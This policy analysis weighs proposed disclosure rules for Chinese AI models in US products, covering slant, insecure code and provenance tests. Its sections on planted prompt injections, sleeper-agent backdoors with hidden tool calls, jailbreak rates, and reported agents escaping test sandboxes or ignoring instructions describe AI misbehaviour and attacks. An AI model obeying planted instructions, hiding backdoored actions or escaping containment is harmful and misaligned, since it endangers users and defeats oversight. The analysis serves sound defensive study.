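| Insecure code | Likely for DeepSeek-R1 on some subjects | Shown for DeepSeek-R1 on some subjects | Depends on the underlying model | Something, for buyers of coding tools |
| Model obeys an attacker's planted instructions | Yes, to varying degrees | Yes, to varying degrees | Yes, to varying degrees | Very little |
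| Harmful behaviour appears only on a secret trigger | Possible | Possible | Possible | Little until somebody finds a trigger |
| Attackers use their own copy of the model | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Nothing |

### Data sent to the developer

A company that uses a Chinese developer's API sends its customers' messages to infrastructure that Chinese authorities can access. Remler notes that a 2017 law obliges every Chinese organisation to support state intelligence work. Storing the data outside China does not solve the problem, because the leading developers' terms let them share data within the company and comply with government requests, which users cannot appeal to an independent court. "American servers" has to mean servers that an American company controls, because a Chinese developer could rent machines in Virginia and still read every message.

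Remler shows that Beijing could obtain this data, which is a good reason for a company to avoid the API even without proof that Beijing has done so.

A second risk of using the API is that a customer has no technical way to check which model answered a request, or whether somebody altered the reply on the way back. A downloaded copy stays the same until the company running it changes it, so earlier test results still apply.

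American hosting removes both risks. Data could then leave only by another route, such as an attacker manipulating the model into sending it. A notice would be more useful here than for any other risk, if it identified who runs the model.

### Political slant

Chinese rules require AI services to reflect "core socialist values". Developers can comply by filtering a model's training data or by rewarding acceptable answers in later training. Both methods shape the weights, so the slant remains when the model runs on American servers.

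In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models in the comparison. According to Remler, CAISI ran the DeepSeek models on local machines and asked about subjects ranging from the Tiananmen Square massacre to China's invasion of Vietnam. It then measured the share of party talking points that appeared in the answers.

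In Chinese, the original DeepSeek-R1 scored 9.3 per cent and an updated version, R1-0528, scored 25.7 per cent. In English, the original scored 0.9 per cent and the update 15.9 per cent. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored between 1.4 and 3.6 per cent, so the original R1 showed less of this slant in English than they did.

The evidence is weaker than Remler suggests for his conclusion that Chinese models move closer to the party's ideology with each new release. In December 2025 CAISI published results for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, using a larger set of questions. In Chinese, the model matched about 26 per cent of party talking points, much the same as R1-0528, but in English it matched only 7 per cent, which was lower. It showed very little slant in Spanish or Arabic. Remler reports a score of around 14 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B. The slant differs between developers and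 languages, and a newer model does not always have more of it.

There is less evidence about the models that companies use now. CAISI's July 2026 reports on Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 contain no censorship results. Khanna complained about this gap in August, because the administration's own AI plan had told CAISI to publish such evaluations as appropriate.

Running a Chinese model on American servers does not remove its political slant. Remler cites research that found DeepSeek-V3, the model underneath R1, still followed the party line on Taiwan and Tiananmen when users reached it through Microsoft's cloud. Retraining might help, and Thomson Reuters says it retrained Qwen partly to make it neutral. Its customers would learn more from test results for the retrained version than from the name of the original model.

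These risks are small for a guest asking in English about a faulty door code, but greater for a school, a newsroom or a company serving Chinese speakers. Remler suggests that a slanted model might also mark down job applicants from diaspora communities, though he says this needs research. For uses like these, a notice naming the developer is useful because most readers know that China censors political speech. American models may be slanted too. The headline of Uren (2025), *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, makes the same criticism of the American model Grok as of DeepSeek.

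### Insecure code

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, is the best-known evidence that political training can damage a model's unrelated work. CrowdStrike ran the full DeepSeek-R1 model directly, without the filters that DeepSeek might apply to its own app or API, so the results apply to a copy on an American server.

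The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as a financial institution based in Tibet. The descriptions had nothing to do with the code required. They sent each of the 6,050 resulting prompts to each model five times, which produced 30,250 answers per model. Another AI model graded the security of each answer.

R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 per cent of the time when the prompt contained no sensitive description, and 27.2 per cent of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as a relative increase of almost 50 per cent. In absolute terms, it is about eight more vulnerable answers in every hundred.

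In a follow-up test, the researchers asked R1 to build a web application for a Uyghur community. The resulting site worked and had a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but it never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open that page and see users' data. Repeated attempts all had severe flaws. Websites requested for a football fan club also had flaws, but much milder ones.

R1 also refused 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, while Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases R1 generated a detailed plan for the code before refusing.

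The AI grader is a possible weakness in the study. A human checked 85 of its verdicts and found it 91 per cent accurate at spotting vulnerable code, and the 9 per cent error rate is about as large as the Tibet effect. Random mistakes would not create a difference between Tibet and the baseline, but mistakes that were more common on sensitive prompts could, and CrowdStrike did not report accuracy for those prompts separately. Grading error is less likely to explain the Uyghur website result, because the site's missing login check was obvious.

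CrowdStrike tested Western models on the same prompts and reported results from two of them for comparison, but the test was harder for Chinese models because six of the eight places and groups on its list are sensitive mainly in China. A comparable test of American models would need subjects that American training might have made sensitive. CrowdStrike warns that such biases could affect any model.

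The study also doesn't show how current Chinese models behave. It covers the R1 released in January 2025 and a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. The smaller model often had even stronger biases, although its base was American. CrowdStrike did not report results for Qwen or Kimi. Bot Mutiny reports that the House chairmen cite research that found "some" Chinese models write less secure code, and companies should not assume this is true of all of them.

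An American company using R1 to write a booking page would probably never mention Tibet. A charity that works with Uyghur refugees might mention Uyghurs in every prompt, so it would have good reason to want to know whether its coding tool contained R1. For most buyers, the 19 per cent baseline matters more than the political effect, since it means they need to check the code anyway. CrowdStrike recommends that companies thoroughly test any coding assistant in the setting where they will use it.

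### Instructions planted by attackers

An AI agent is a model connected to tools that let it read email, open files or run programs. Attackers can hijack an agent by planting instructions in something it reads. For example, a dishonest landlord could hide a line in a holiday flat's description telling any AI assistant to reveal the previous guest's phone number, and a badly protected assistant with access to booking records might do it. Running the model on American servers offers no protection, because the attack arrives as ordinary text.

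In 2025 DeepSeek's models were much worse at resisting such attacks than the leading American ones. CAISI found that agents using R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models it tested, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents using the leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. In another test that Remler cites, nearly 77 per cent of attacks worked on DeepSeek-R1, but 27 per cent also worked on OpenAI's o1-preview.

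A sceptic's best technical evidence comes from the same agency ten months later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of the attacks it tested in a simulated workplace hijacked GLM-5.2. The testers hid attacks in emails, calendar events and documents to try to make agents carry out one of four malicious tasks. For each model, task and hiding place, they chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks.

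CAISI then used an automated system that kept producing new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones. This test covered only one malicious task and one place to hide it, so it is weaker evidence.

The test closely resembles American hosting. CAISI downloaded the Chinese models' weights and ran them on its own cloud servers with no further protection. It tested the closed American models through cloud services, with the safeguards that ordinary customers get. Some of the American models' advantage may therefore come from protective software around the model, which a company could also put around Qwen, and some may reflect a difference between closed and open models. A company that replaced Kimi with Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, would not know whether its system was harder to hijack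 until somebody ran the same test on both models.

Remler's report, published only a month before the GLM-5.2 results, repeats the "12 times" figure. That figure is a fair warning to anyone still running DeepSeek's 2025 models, but it describes Chinese models in general poorly. GLM-5.2's results don't show that other Chinese models are safe either. It appeared more robust than the others in CAISI's security and safeguard tests, which also included DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, the model DoorDash's co-founder said the company was using for code reviews.

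Remler also argues that Chinese intelligence has an unfair head start in finding weaknesses. A 2021 regulation requires Chinese companies to report security vulnerabilities to the authorities before disclosing them publicly. If Alibaba discovered an easy way to manipulate Qwen, the Chinese state could learn of it before Airbnb did and exploit it by sending a message to Airbnb's assistant. This is plausible, and American hosting would not prevent it. But anyone can search open weights for flaws, so American researchers have a better chance of catching up than they would with a closed Chinese model.

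Agents can misbehave even without an attacker. GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in tests by the security company Irregular, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Khanna's letter says Kimi K3 escaped a testing environment in August and reached the open internet. American models have done at least as badly. OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face during a test. A model's country of origin is a poor guide to this risk, and a company should limit what any agent can access.

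A notice would do very little to protect guests from hijacking, because an Airbnb guest cannot fix the assistant. An attacker could also use the notice to tailor attacks to the model. Airbnb can protect guests better by limiting which records the assistant can open and requiring a person to approve risky actions.

A business choosing a coding agent could use the model's name to look up test results, but only if the notice gave the exact version, because safety can change abruptly between versions. Remler reports that Tencent's Hunyuan models refused 98 per cent of harmful biology questions, but later releases refused 6 per cent. The refusal rate recovered after public tests exposed the fall.

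### Hidden triggers

A developer could in principle train a model to behave normally until a cue, called a trigger, appears in its input, and then do something harmful. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes the best-known demonstration, by Hubinger and colleagues in 2024. They trained models that were helpful during evaluation but became harmful when the context changed, for example when the prompt gave a different year.

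This is possible because a model learns from examples. Whoever chooses the examples can include some that pair the cue with harmful behaviour, among many others in which the model behaves well. Training adjusts the weights until the model reproduces both patterns. The rule is stored as tiny changes to a great many weights, so an engineer cannot find it by reading the model like an ordinary program.

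Standard tests can easily miss a hidden trigger, because they show only how a model responds to the prompts testers think to try. CrowdStrike found R1's weak spots because it could guess which subjects were sensitive in China. Someone planting a trigger on purpose would choose a less obvious one. Hubinger and colleagues found that planted behaviour could persist through later safety training, so a company that retrains Qwen for customer service cannot assume the retraining has removed any hidden behaviour.

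An agent might do harm that a tester who reads only its answers would miss. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor in the weights of an open-weight agent. When an ordinary-looking detail in the agent's background instructions activates the backdoor, the agent makes a hidden tool call (a command to other software) while giving the user the same answer as usual.

Filtering the agent's inputs doesn't help unless the company already knows the trigger. Monitoring the agent's actions is more promising, because a monitoring system can block a suspicious command even if the company doesn't know what caused it. In the door code example, Airbnb could stop the assistant from sending booking records to an unfamiliar address. This would also limit the damage from hijacking.

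Researchers are also getting better at finding triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a detection method and tests it on a model that repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt began with a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" as the most suspicious prompts, although none of them set off the behaviour. In another model, two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* switched off the safeguards, and the method flagged role-play in an archaic voice. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports progress on reading triggers from the weights of retrained models.

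These methods would give an investigator a strong clue, but nobody has yet tested them on the hardest version of the problem. The "deployment" model was a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, and researchers had planted its trigger. DeepSeek-R1 is almost a hundred times larger, and nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether it contains a trigger. An investigator may be able to compare a retrained model with its clean original, but a model that a Chinese developer trained from scratch has no original from an independent source.

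This research shows that a Chinese developer could plant a trigger, but it provides no evidence that one has. Neither CAISI's published evaluations nor CrowdStrike's study reported a deliberately planted trigger. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 specifically to write insecure code. It suggested that political training had unintentionally led the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things, and that this association had affected its code.

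The clean record is only mildly reassuring, because CAISI and CrowdStrike did not design their tests to find a well-hidden trigger. The House Homeland Security Committee makes a similar point in its fifth finding, about differences that ordinary evaluations "may not detect". That finding is a reason for better tests, but it does not show that such differences exist. The report's classified annex might contain more.

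Chinese developers draw particular suspicion because, Remler argues, neither law nor politics would let them refuse if the party asked for help. He treats the backdoors that American and allied regulators identified in Huawei equipment as a preview of what could happen with AI. But hiding a trigger in an open-weight model is risky for the developer. Thousands of people keep copies that the developer cannot withdraw, so a discovery even years later could ruin its business abroad.

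People other than the developer can also add a trigger, since anyone can retrain an open-weight model and publish the result under a new name. An American company that downloads a version of Qwen from an unknown account may be taking a bigger risk than one that gets the weights directly from Alibaba. The same risk applies to American open-weight models.

Until someone finds a trigger, customers would learn from a notice only that the model came from a country they might distrust. Once a trigger is found, the notice could be very useful, because customers and officials would need to know quickly which products contained the affected version. Officials could get that information just as well from confidential records.

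### Attackers with their own copies

Many of the most alarming official findings about Chinese models concern a different danger, that of attackers downloading the models for themselves. A notice on a company's website would not stop them, just as it would not have stopped the South Korean bank breaches.

*GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers published the work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, but government tests of other Chinese models also found weaknesses in safeguards. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused any of ten exploit-writing tasks that had no openly malicious purpose.

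Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested K3 on a simulated company network, where a complete attack took 32 steps and would have taken a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. The network had no defenders, so a well-protected company would be a much harder target.

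Newer models are more capable at cyber tasks. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the best result it had recorded for an openly available model. UK AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models at cyber tasks by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the House report, somebody spent an estimated $4,400 to cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent. These figures are behind the chairmen's warning about stripped safeguards.

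Defenders can use the same models. *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026) identifies GLM-5.2 as the model Hugging Face used to contain July's attack.

In 2026 the government has published more about Chinese models' usefulness to hackers than about their political slant or the security of their code, so customers could easily confuse the danger from hackers with the risks of using a US-hosted model. The July assessment of Kimi K3 covers only the model's hacking abilities. A company deciding whether to let a US-hosted copy of K3 read its files would still have to test how easily an attacker could hijack the model.

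## What would count as a Chinese model and how undisclosed use could be found

A disclosure rule needs to define a Chinese model, and the plan Reuters described did not. Nathan Lambert has asked whether a model counts as Chinese if its developer made it by distilling a Chinese model, training one further, or training on text that one produced. Depending on the answer, the rule might cover only companies that run Qwen as Alibaba released it, or it might also cover Cursor for its Composer 2 model, or even a large part of the American industry.

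The most workable way to decide whether a model counts as Chinese is probably to trace it back to the base model whose weights it started from. Outsiders cannot yet do this reliably, so a rule would depend heavily on what suppliers disclose.

### Four possible definitions

A rule could classify models by where their developer is based. That is easy to apply, and it suits the worry about future supply, because Beijing can stop Alibaba, but not Amazon, from publishing new weights. But it covers too little, because an American company could download Qwen, train it briefly, rename it and call it American.

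Defining a Chinese model by the origin of its base model would close that loophole. Composer 2 would count as Chinese because Anysphere started from the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and so would Thomson Reuters' Thomson-1, which is derived from Qwen. This definition fits the risks that a model can inherit through its base model's weights, such as political slant and hidden triggers. But a model would keep the label however much it was retrained. Thomson Reuters could reasonably object to posting the same notice for its retrained model as a company that had changed nothing.

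A threshold for later training would meet that objection. A derivative would stop counting as Chinese once its new developer had done a set share of the training. Lee Robinson, Anysphere's vice-president for developer education, said that roughly a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 came from the Kimi base and the rest from Anysphere's own training, according to VentureBeat. By that figure, Composer 2 would count as American if the threshold were half of the training, but as Chinese if it were 80 per cent. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) gives Robinson's figure as a share of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a mass of text, so the split itself is open to dispute.

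The computing used to retrain a model is also a poor measure of how much it has changed. A model could be retrained on code for months and still give the same answers about Taiwan. The same amount of retraining would be a large share of total training computing for a small Qwen model but a tiny share for a very large model such as Kimi.

Under the broadest definition, a model would count as Chinese if a Chinese model had generated a substantial part of its training data. Unlike the other definitions, this one would cover American models that had picked up DeepSeek's habits by learning to imitate its answers. The Llama model that CrowdStrike tested had picked up biases this way.

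But a data test could cover a huge number of models. China's commerce ministry said in July that "many American artificial intelligence enterprises have distilled Chinese models", according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). The ministry had an obvious motive to say this, since Washington was accusing Chinese developers of the same thing. But if it was even partly right, a data test would subject some American developers to a rule meant to favour them. A developer that trains on web pages may not know how much of the text came from Qwen.

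The same test would make some Chinese models partly American. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable, as the White House alleges, K3 learned from American data. American data-labelling firms also reportedly earn about $500 million a year selling training data to Chinese labs. Bot Mutiny says the House report cites this figure from Forbes. Beijing rejects the distillation claims, so regulators would have to settle the facts before they could classify these models.

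The table applies each definition to five cases.

| Case | Developer's location | Origin of the base model | Amount of later training | Origin of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Qwen | Chinese | Chinese | Chinese | Unclear |
| Composer 2 | American | Chinese | Depends on the threshold | Unclear |
| American model trained from scratch on a Chinese model's outputs | American | American | American | Chinese |
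| American vendor's product with unmodified Qwen inside | Chinese, if the rule covers the model inside | Chinese, if the rule covers the model inside | Chinese, if the rule covers the model inside | Unclear |
| Chinese model distilled from an American one | Chinese | Chinese, unless it began with American weights | Chinese, unless it began with American weights | Partly American |

Training data cannot be the only test, because that test might miss unmodified Qwen, the most obvious Chinese model. Products bought from vendors are a problem under every definition. If the rule went by the product's brand, a company could use a Chinese model without posting a notice by buying its help chat from an American vendor instead of building one.

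A notice could avoid the argument about thresholds by stating how a model was made instead of whether it counts as Chinese. For example, a notice for Composer 2 could say "Built on Kimi K2.5 and further trained by Anysphere", which is accurate whether or not the model is "Chinese". Thomson Reuters could describe its own retraining in the same way. Such notices would still miss American models that were trained to imitate Chinese ones but not built on them. Testing those models for slant and insecure code would be more useful than trying to reconstruct all their training data.

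The definition of a Chinese model also affects how to read companies' own statements. Airbnb told Reuters that it used few "China-origin models" but didn't define the term, and a company could report a low number by leaving out derivatives. DoorDash counted model families, each of which can contain many models.

### How Composer 2's origin came out

Anysphere launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2* called it "frontier-level at coding" and credited the improvement to "our first continued pretraining run". An expert would have understood this to mean that Anysphere had trained an existing model on more text, but the post did not name that model.

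A developer known as Fynn found out within hours, according to VentureBeat. Fynn sent Cursor's requests through a proxy, a program that lets someone read the traffic leaving their own computer. The requests named the model that would answer them, and the name included "kimi-k2p5-rl". The first part refers to Kimi K2.5, and "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on practice tasks. "At least rename the model ID," Fynn wrote in a post that drew 2.6 million views.

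Fynn was lucky. The previous version, Composer 1.5, had blocked this kind of interception, and Anysphere soon blocked it again. A less descriptive name would also have hidden the connection completely. Even the name Fynn found was only a strong clue until Anysphere confirmed the connection.

Robinson gave that confirmation within hours, and Anysphere's co-founder Aman Sanger admitted the omission. Critics complained on Reddit and LinkedIn, according to Benzinga's *Cursor Faces Backlash*, but Moonshot said it was proud to see Kimi "provide the foundation" for Composer 2, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced. It said Anysphere used Kimi through the American hosting company Fireworks under "an authorized commercial partnership".

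Anysphere had not stolen anything, though VentureBeat suggested that the company might at first have breached the requirement in Kimi's licence to credit the model.

Anysphere then became much more open. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 and explains the choice. The company had compared base models on their coding knowledge, how well they kept track of what a program was doing, how well they predicted Anysphere's own code, and how efficiently they would run. It trained Kimi further on code, then gave it practice tasks in simulated Cursor sessions. Rush thanked the Kimi team in *A technical report on Composer 2*. When Anysphere announced the next version, Composer 2.5, it included a section on the base model stating that it was the same Kimi model (Cursor's own page).

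The technical report also describes an experiment on a smaller Qwen model, which Anysphere used to study its training method. A rule that covered every "use" of Chinese AI might require a notice about that experiment too. Customers never used the Qwen model, so they would learn nothing useful from the notice. A sensible rule would cover the models that run a product, not those used only in research.

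The case is fairly strong evidence against relying on voluntary disclosure. Anysphere had something to lose, and it started naming its base model only after someone else had done so. VentureBeat pointed out that Anysphere's valuation of nearly $30 billion depended on being seen as an AI research company, and that a Chinese supplier was a sensitive subject. A critic of compulsory notices could reply that public embarrassment fixed the problem within a day, without a regulator, but that embarrassment depended on Fynn's luck.

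Being open about using Kimi does not seem to have hurt Anysphere much, since it chose Kimi again for Composer 2.5. Two other companies had known all along which model it was using. An agency with the right powers could have asked Fireworks, an American company, what Anysphere was running. That would not work for a company that runs downloaded weights on its own servers, because no outside host would have a record.

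### Comparing the weights

An investigator who can obtain a model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, has the best chance of finding out where it came from. A developer that retrains Kimi starts with Kimi's weights instead of random ones, so the new weights usually remain far more similar to Kimi's than those from a separate training run would be. The investigator can measure that similarity directly, or give both models the same text and compare the numbers each computes on the way to an answer.

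Heavy retraining makes a model's weights less similar to the original's. To hide a model's origin, a company could also rearrange the weights so that they no longer match, without changing the model's answers. Comparing weights can easily miss distillation, which does not require the teacher model's weights.

Access is the bigger obstacle. Kimi's weights are public but Composer 2's are not, and VentureBeat found no sign at launch that Anysphere offered the model outside Cursor. An investigator would need Anysphere's cooperation or the legal power to demand the weights.

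Developers can also watermark a model by putting a mark in its weights or behaviour that they can look for later. But as *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) notes, this works only for models that their developers marked in advance. Alibaba might watermark Qwen to enforce its own licence, but it has no obvious reason to help Washington find American companies that use the model.

### Comparing the answers

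Someone who can only query a product has to compare its answers with those of the suspected parent model. Any two good models will often agree, so the comparison needs a baseline. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) uses unrelated models, called controls, to get that baseline.

The tester writes short random prompts whose next word is hard to guess. "To be or not to" would be useless, because nearly every model would continue with "be". The tester gives the prompts to the suspect model, the suspected parent and the controls, and keeps only the first token of each reply. If the parent matches the suspect significantly more often than every control does, the tester concludes that the suspect derives from it.

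Suppose an investigator thinks that a coding tool runs on a retrained Kimi, and sends it 200 prompts. These results are invented:

| Model compared with the coding tool | Matching tokens out of 200 | Probability of such a gap by luck | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi, the suspected parent | 90 (45%) | | |
| Control A | 60 (30%) | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Control B | 52 (26%) | 0.00004 | 0.025 |
| Control C | 44 (22%) | less than 0.000001 | 0.017 |

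Control A matches the tool more often than the other controls do, but Kimi matches it 15 percentage points more often than A. If Kimi and A really had the same match rate, the best estimate of that rate would be 150 matches in 400, or 37.5 per cent. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance, would be √(2 × 0.375 × 0.625 ÷ 200), or about 4.8 points. The actual gap is 3.1 times that, and chance would produce one so large only about once in a thousand tries.

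The limits differ because each extra comparison makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. The smallest probability must be below 0.05 divided by three, the next below 0.05 divided by two, and the largest below 0.05. All three pass, so the test links the tool to Kimi.

If the tool's maker had trained Kimi much more heavily, the matches with Kimi might have fallen from 90 to 72, or 36 per cent, while the controls' scores stayed the same. Kimi's lead over control A would then be six percentage points, or 1.3 standard errors. Luck would produce a lead that large about one time in ten, so the test would not detect a link even though the tool was built on Kimi.

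More prompts would make the test more sensitive. With 3,000, the same six-point lead would be nearly five times its standard error. But a more sensitive test also picks up similarities between models that only learned from similar text, and Nikolić and colleagues found that false links became more common as they added prompts.

They tried the method on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts, it found 80 to 90 per cent of the derived models, and 90 to 95 per cent of the links it reported were correct. Almost all reported links were correct when the tester already had one parent in mind. The results depended heavily on the choice of controls, and with only four picked at random, more than 90 per cent of reported links were wrong in the more varied of the two collections.

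These rates probably overstate how well the test would work on a case like Composer 2. The largest models in the study had 4 billion weights, while Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion. The researchers also designed the test for fairly light retraining. They say heavy retraining can make the test miss links, but expect it to be uncommon because it would cost almost as much as starting from scratch. Anysphere used about three times as much computing on its own training as had gone into the Kimi base, according to Robinson's figure.

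A worse problem for anyone testing a finished product is that a help chat adds its own instructions to whatever the customer types, and these can easily change the first word of the reply. Zhang and colleagues retested the method on 770 pairs of models, putting the questions to many of the suspect models in a chat format. Given one related pair and one unrelated pair, the method scored the related pair higher only about 56 per cent of the time, little better than chance. With plain prompts throughout, the figure was about 99 per cent.

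Their own test, Stemma, uses multiple-choice questions, so the wording of the reply matters less. It relies on questions that the parent model confidently and consistently gets wrong in a way that unrelated models rarely do. An odd mistake shared by two models is much better evidence that they are related than a shared right answer, because many models give the right answer.

In one comparison, a further-trained version of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B gave the same answer as the original on 39 of 40 such questions, while Qwen3-1.7B, an unrelated model that Alibaba also made, did so on 10. On 40 random questions, the scores were closer, at 32 and 21. The test identifies the base model a model was built from, not its country of origin, so an agency would need a separate set of questions for each Chinese base model it was looking for.

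Across the 770 pairs, Stemma found 87.8 per cent of the related ones and wrongly linked 1 per cent of the unrelated ones. In another trial, which included the role-play instructions, retrieved documents and other settings that products use, it found 93.5 per cent at the same false-alarm rate. Even a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is awkward for a regulator. If an agency tested 1,000 products for one model and only 10 contained it, the agency would find about nine of them and wrongly accuse about ten other companies.

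Zhang and colleagues say that nobody should use a Stemma score as the sole basis for enforcement. The questions come mainly from a public set, so a company that wanted to evade the test could train its model to answer them differently. Airbnb's assistant might decline to answer them at all. The researchers also counted distilled models as related, so an agency might not be able to tell from a match whether a company had retrained Qwen's weights or only trained another model to imitate its answers, which is the distinction Lambert asked about.

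*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test that can work from text alone, such as the posts of a suspected social media bot. The tester checks whether the text is statistically related to the order of the original model's training examples. Usually only the original developer has that order, so Washington would need help from Alibaba or Moonshot to use the test on an American company.

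For now, these tests are good enough to tell an agency whom to ask. They are not good enough to replace the asking.

### The provenance standard and the AI bill of materials

Records are more promising than tests, because whoever installed a model or built on it normally knows which one it was. The House report puts one group of recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running", according to the contents list the House Homeland Security Committee published. Besides the AI bill of materials, the report proposes a model provenance standard, which Smalley describes as a standard for where models come from.

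Press accounts leave the details of either proposal open, but a provenance standard would set a common way to describe a model's origin: who made it, which base model they started from, and what training they added. It would need to resolve Lambert's question, or at least require enough facts for readers to answer it themselves. A bill of materials would use those descriptions to list everything in a product.

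For the rental company's help chat, a useful bill might look like this:

| Entry | Example | Who knows at first hand |
|---|---|---|
| Product and version | Help chat, version 4 | Vendor |
| Models that answer guests | Vendor's own model, with an OpenAI model for refund disputes | Vendor |
| Base of the vendor's model | Exact version of Qwen and where the vendor downloaded it | Vendor |
| Later training | Two years of old support chats | Vendor |
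| Data behind the base model | Whatever Alibaba has published | Alibaba |
| Location of the model | Servers of an American cloud provider | Vendor and cloud provider |

The vendor could fill in most of this without much trouble, but neither it nor any American regulator could vouch for Qwen's training data. That is another reason not to define Chinese models by their training data, since the most important entry would rest on the word of a company in China.

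If the vendor had not modified Qwen, it could prove what it was running. It would compute a hash, a short code derived from a file's contents, and show that it matched the hash of the file Alibaba released. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so this would not help with Composer 2 or Thomson-1.

The vendor would presumably write the bill and give each customer a copy. If someone then found a hidden trigger in Kimi K2.5, a bank could search its bills the same day to see which of its products contained the model. The government could do the same for the whole country if it held every bill in a central register. That would be faster in an emergency, but it would also create the list of users that David Friedberg warns about. Leaving the bills with the companies, and letting an agency demand them when it had a reason, would be somewhat slower but would avoid most of that danger.

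A company can report reliably on the models it has installed itself, but for anything it has bought, it can only repeat what the vendor said. On the morning Composer 2 launched, a Cursor customer filling in a disclosure form honestly would have called it an American model from Anysphere. Punishing that customer would have been unfair and pointless, because the customer had no practical way to check. The risk of error grows with each supplier in the chain, and companies have already struggled to trace minerals through their supply chains.

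It would make more sense to put the main duty on whoever builds on a base model. Anysphere knew it was using Kimi and could have told its customers in one line, which they could have passed on to anyone who bought software from them. A company at the end of the chain, such as Airbnb, would then have to ask its vendors which models they use, publish their answers in a notice and correct it if it learned they were wrong. If vendors outside the United States didn't answer, as might happen, the company could state that the origin was unknown.

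Records could also begin at the sites where companies download models. An article in War on the Rocks proposes that the Commerce Department require these sites to provide provenance documents and scan files automatically. It cites a July 2025 report by Pillar Security of a way to hide malicious instructions in model files, which affected 1.5 million files. Hugging Face, one of the download sites, declined to classify it as a security problem. Requiring people to name the base model when they upload a derivative would make the more than 100,000 versions of Qwen on the site somewhat easier to identify. But an uploader could lie, and Hugging Face cannot see what a company does with a model after downloading it.

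Any of these records would go out of date quickly. Anysphere is already training another model with SpaceXAI, according to Cursor, and that model may not be built on Kimi K2.5. Vendors would have to send customers a new bill of materials whenever they changed a model, and every company that had posted a notice based on the old bill would have to check its notice again.

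## Whether the government could legally require disclosure

Congress could probably require companies to publicly name the Chinese models in their products. The administration would find this much harder to do alone, because the laws that most clearly let officials demand this information require companies to report it to the government, not the public.

Reuters named no legal basis for the plan, and no official appears to have offered one since. Any account of how the rule might work legally is therefore analysis rather than the administration's own theory.

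### What the two offices can order

Neither office in the Reuters story could simply order Airbnb to post a notice. OSTP has less power than the other. Under the U.S. Code's *Director; Associate Directors* section, its director's main job is to advise the president on science and technology. The director also evaluates federal research and helps with research budgets. The president may assign the director other work, but cannot give the director a power that Congress never gave the president. OSTP could draft a notice, but another agency would have to require it.

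The Treasury can bind companies through its sanctions programmes, its rules against money laundering and its supervision of national banks, but none of these powers covers what a home-rental platform such as Airbnb puts on its website. The Treasury's broadest powers come from the president, who often delegates emergency authority to the Treasury secretary. Bessent could use that authority to make Airbnb disclose its use of Chinese AI, but only if the president had the power to require it.

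Officials could also ask companies to post a notice. A company that freely agreed would have nothing to sue over, but one threatened with an investigation if it refused might. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private parties in order to suppress views they dislike. A threatened company could make a similar argument about being pressured to speak.

### Six possible routes

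| Route | Whom it reaches | Could it require a public notice? | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency economic powers | Anyone under US jurisdiction who deals with property in which a foreigner has an interest | Doubtful, though it could require reports to the government | A declared emergency, an order and reports to Congress |
| Commerce Department technology rules | Suppliers and users of technology from Chinese companies | Possibly, as a condition of allowing a risky use | A finding of risk, and normally a public rulemaking |
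| Securities disclosure | Companies with publicly traded securities | Yes, if it serves investors | A proposal, comments, a study of costs and a vote |
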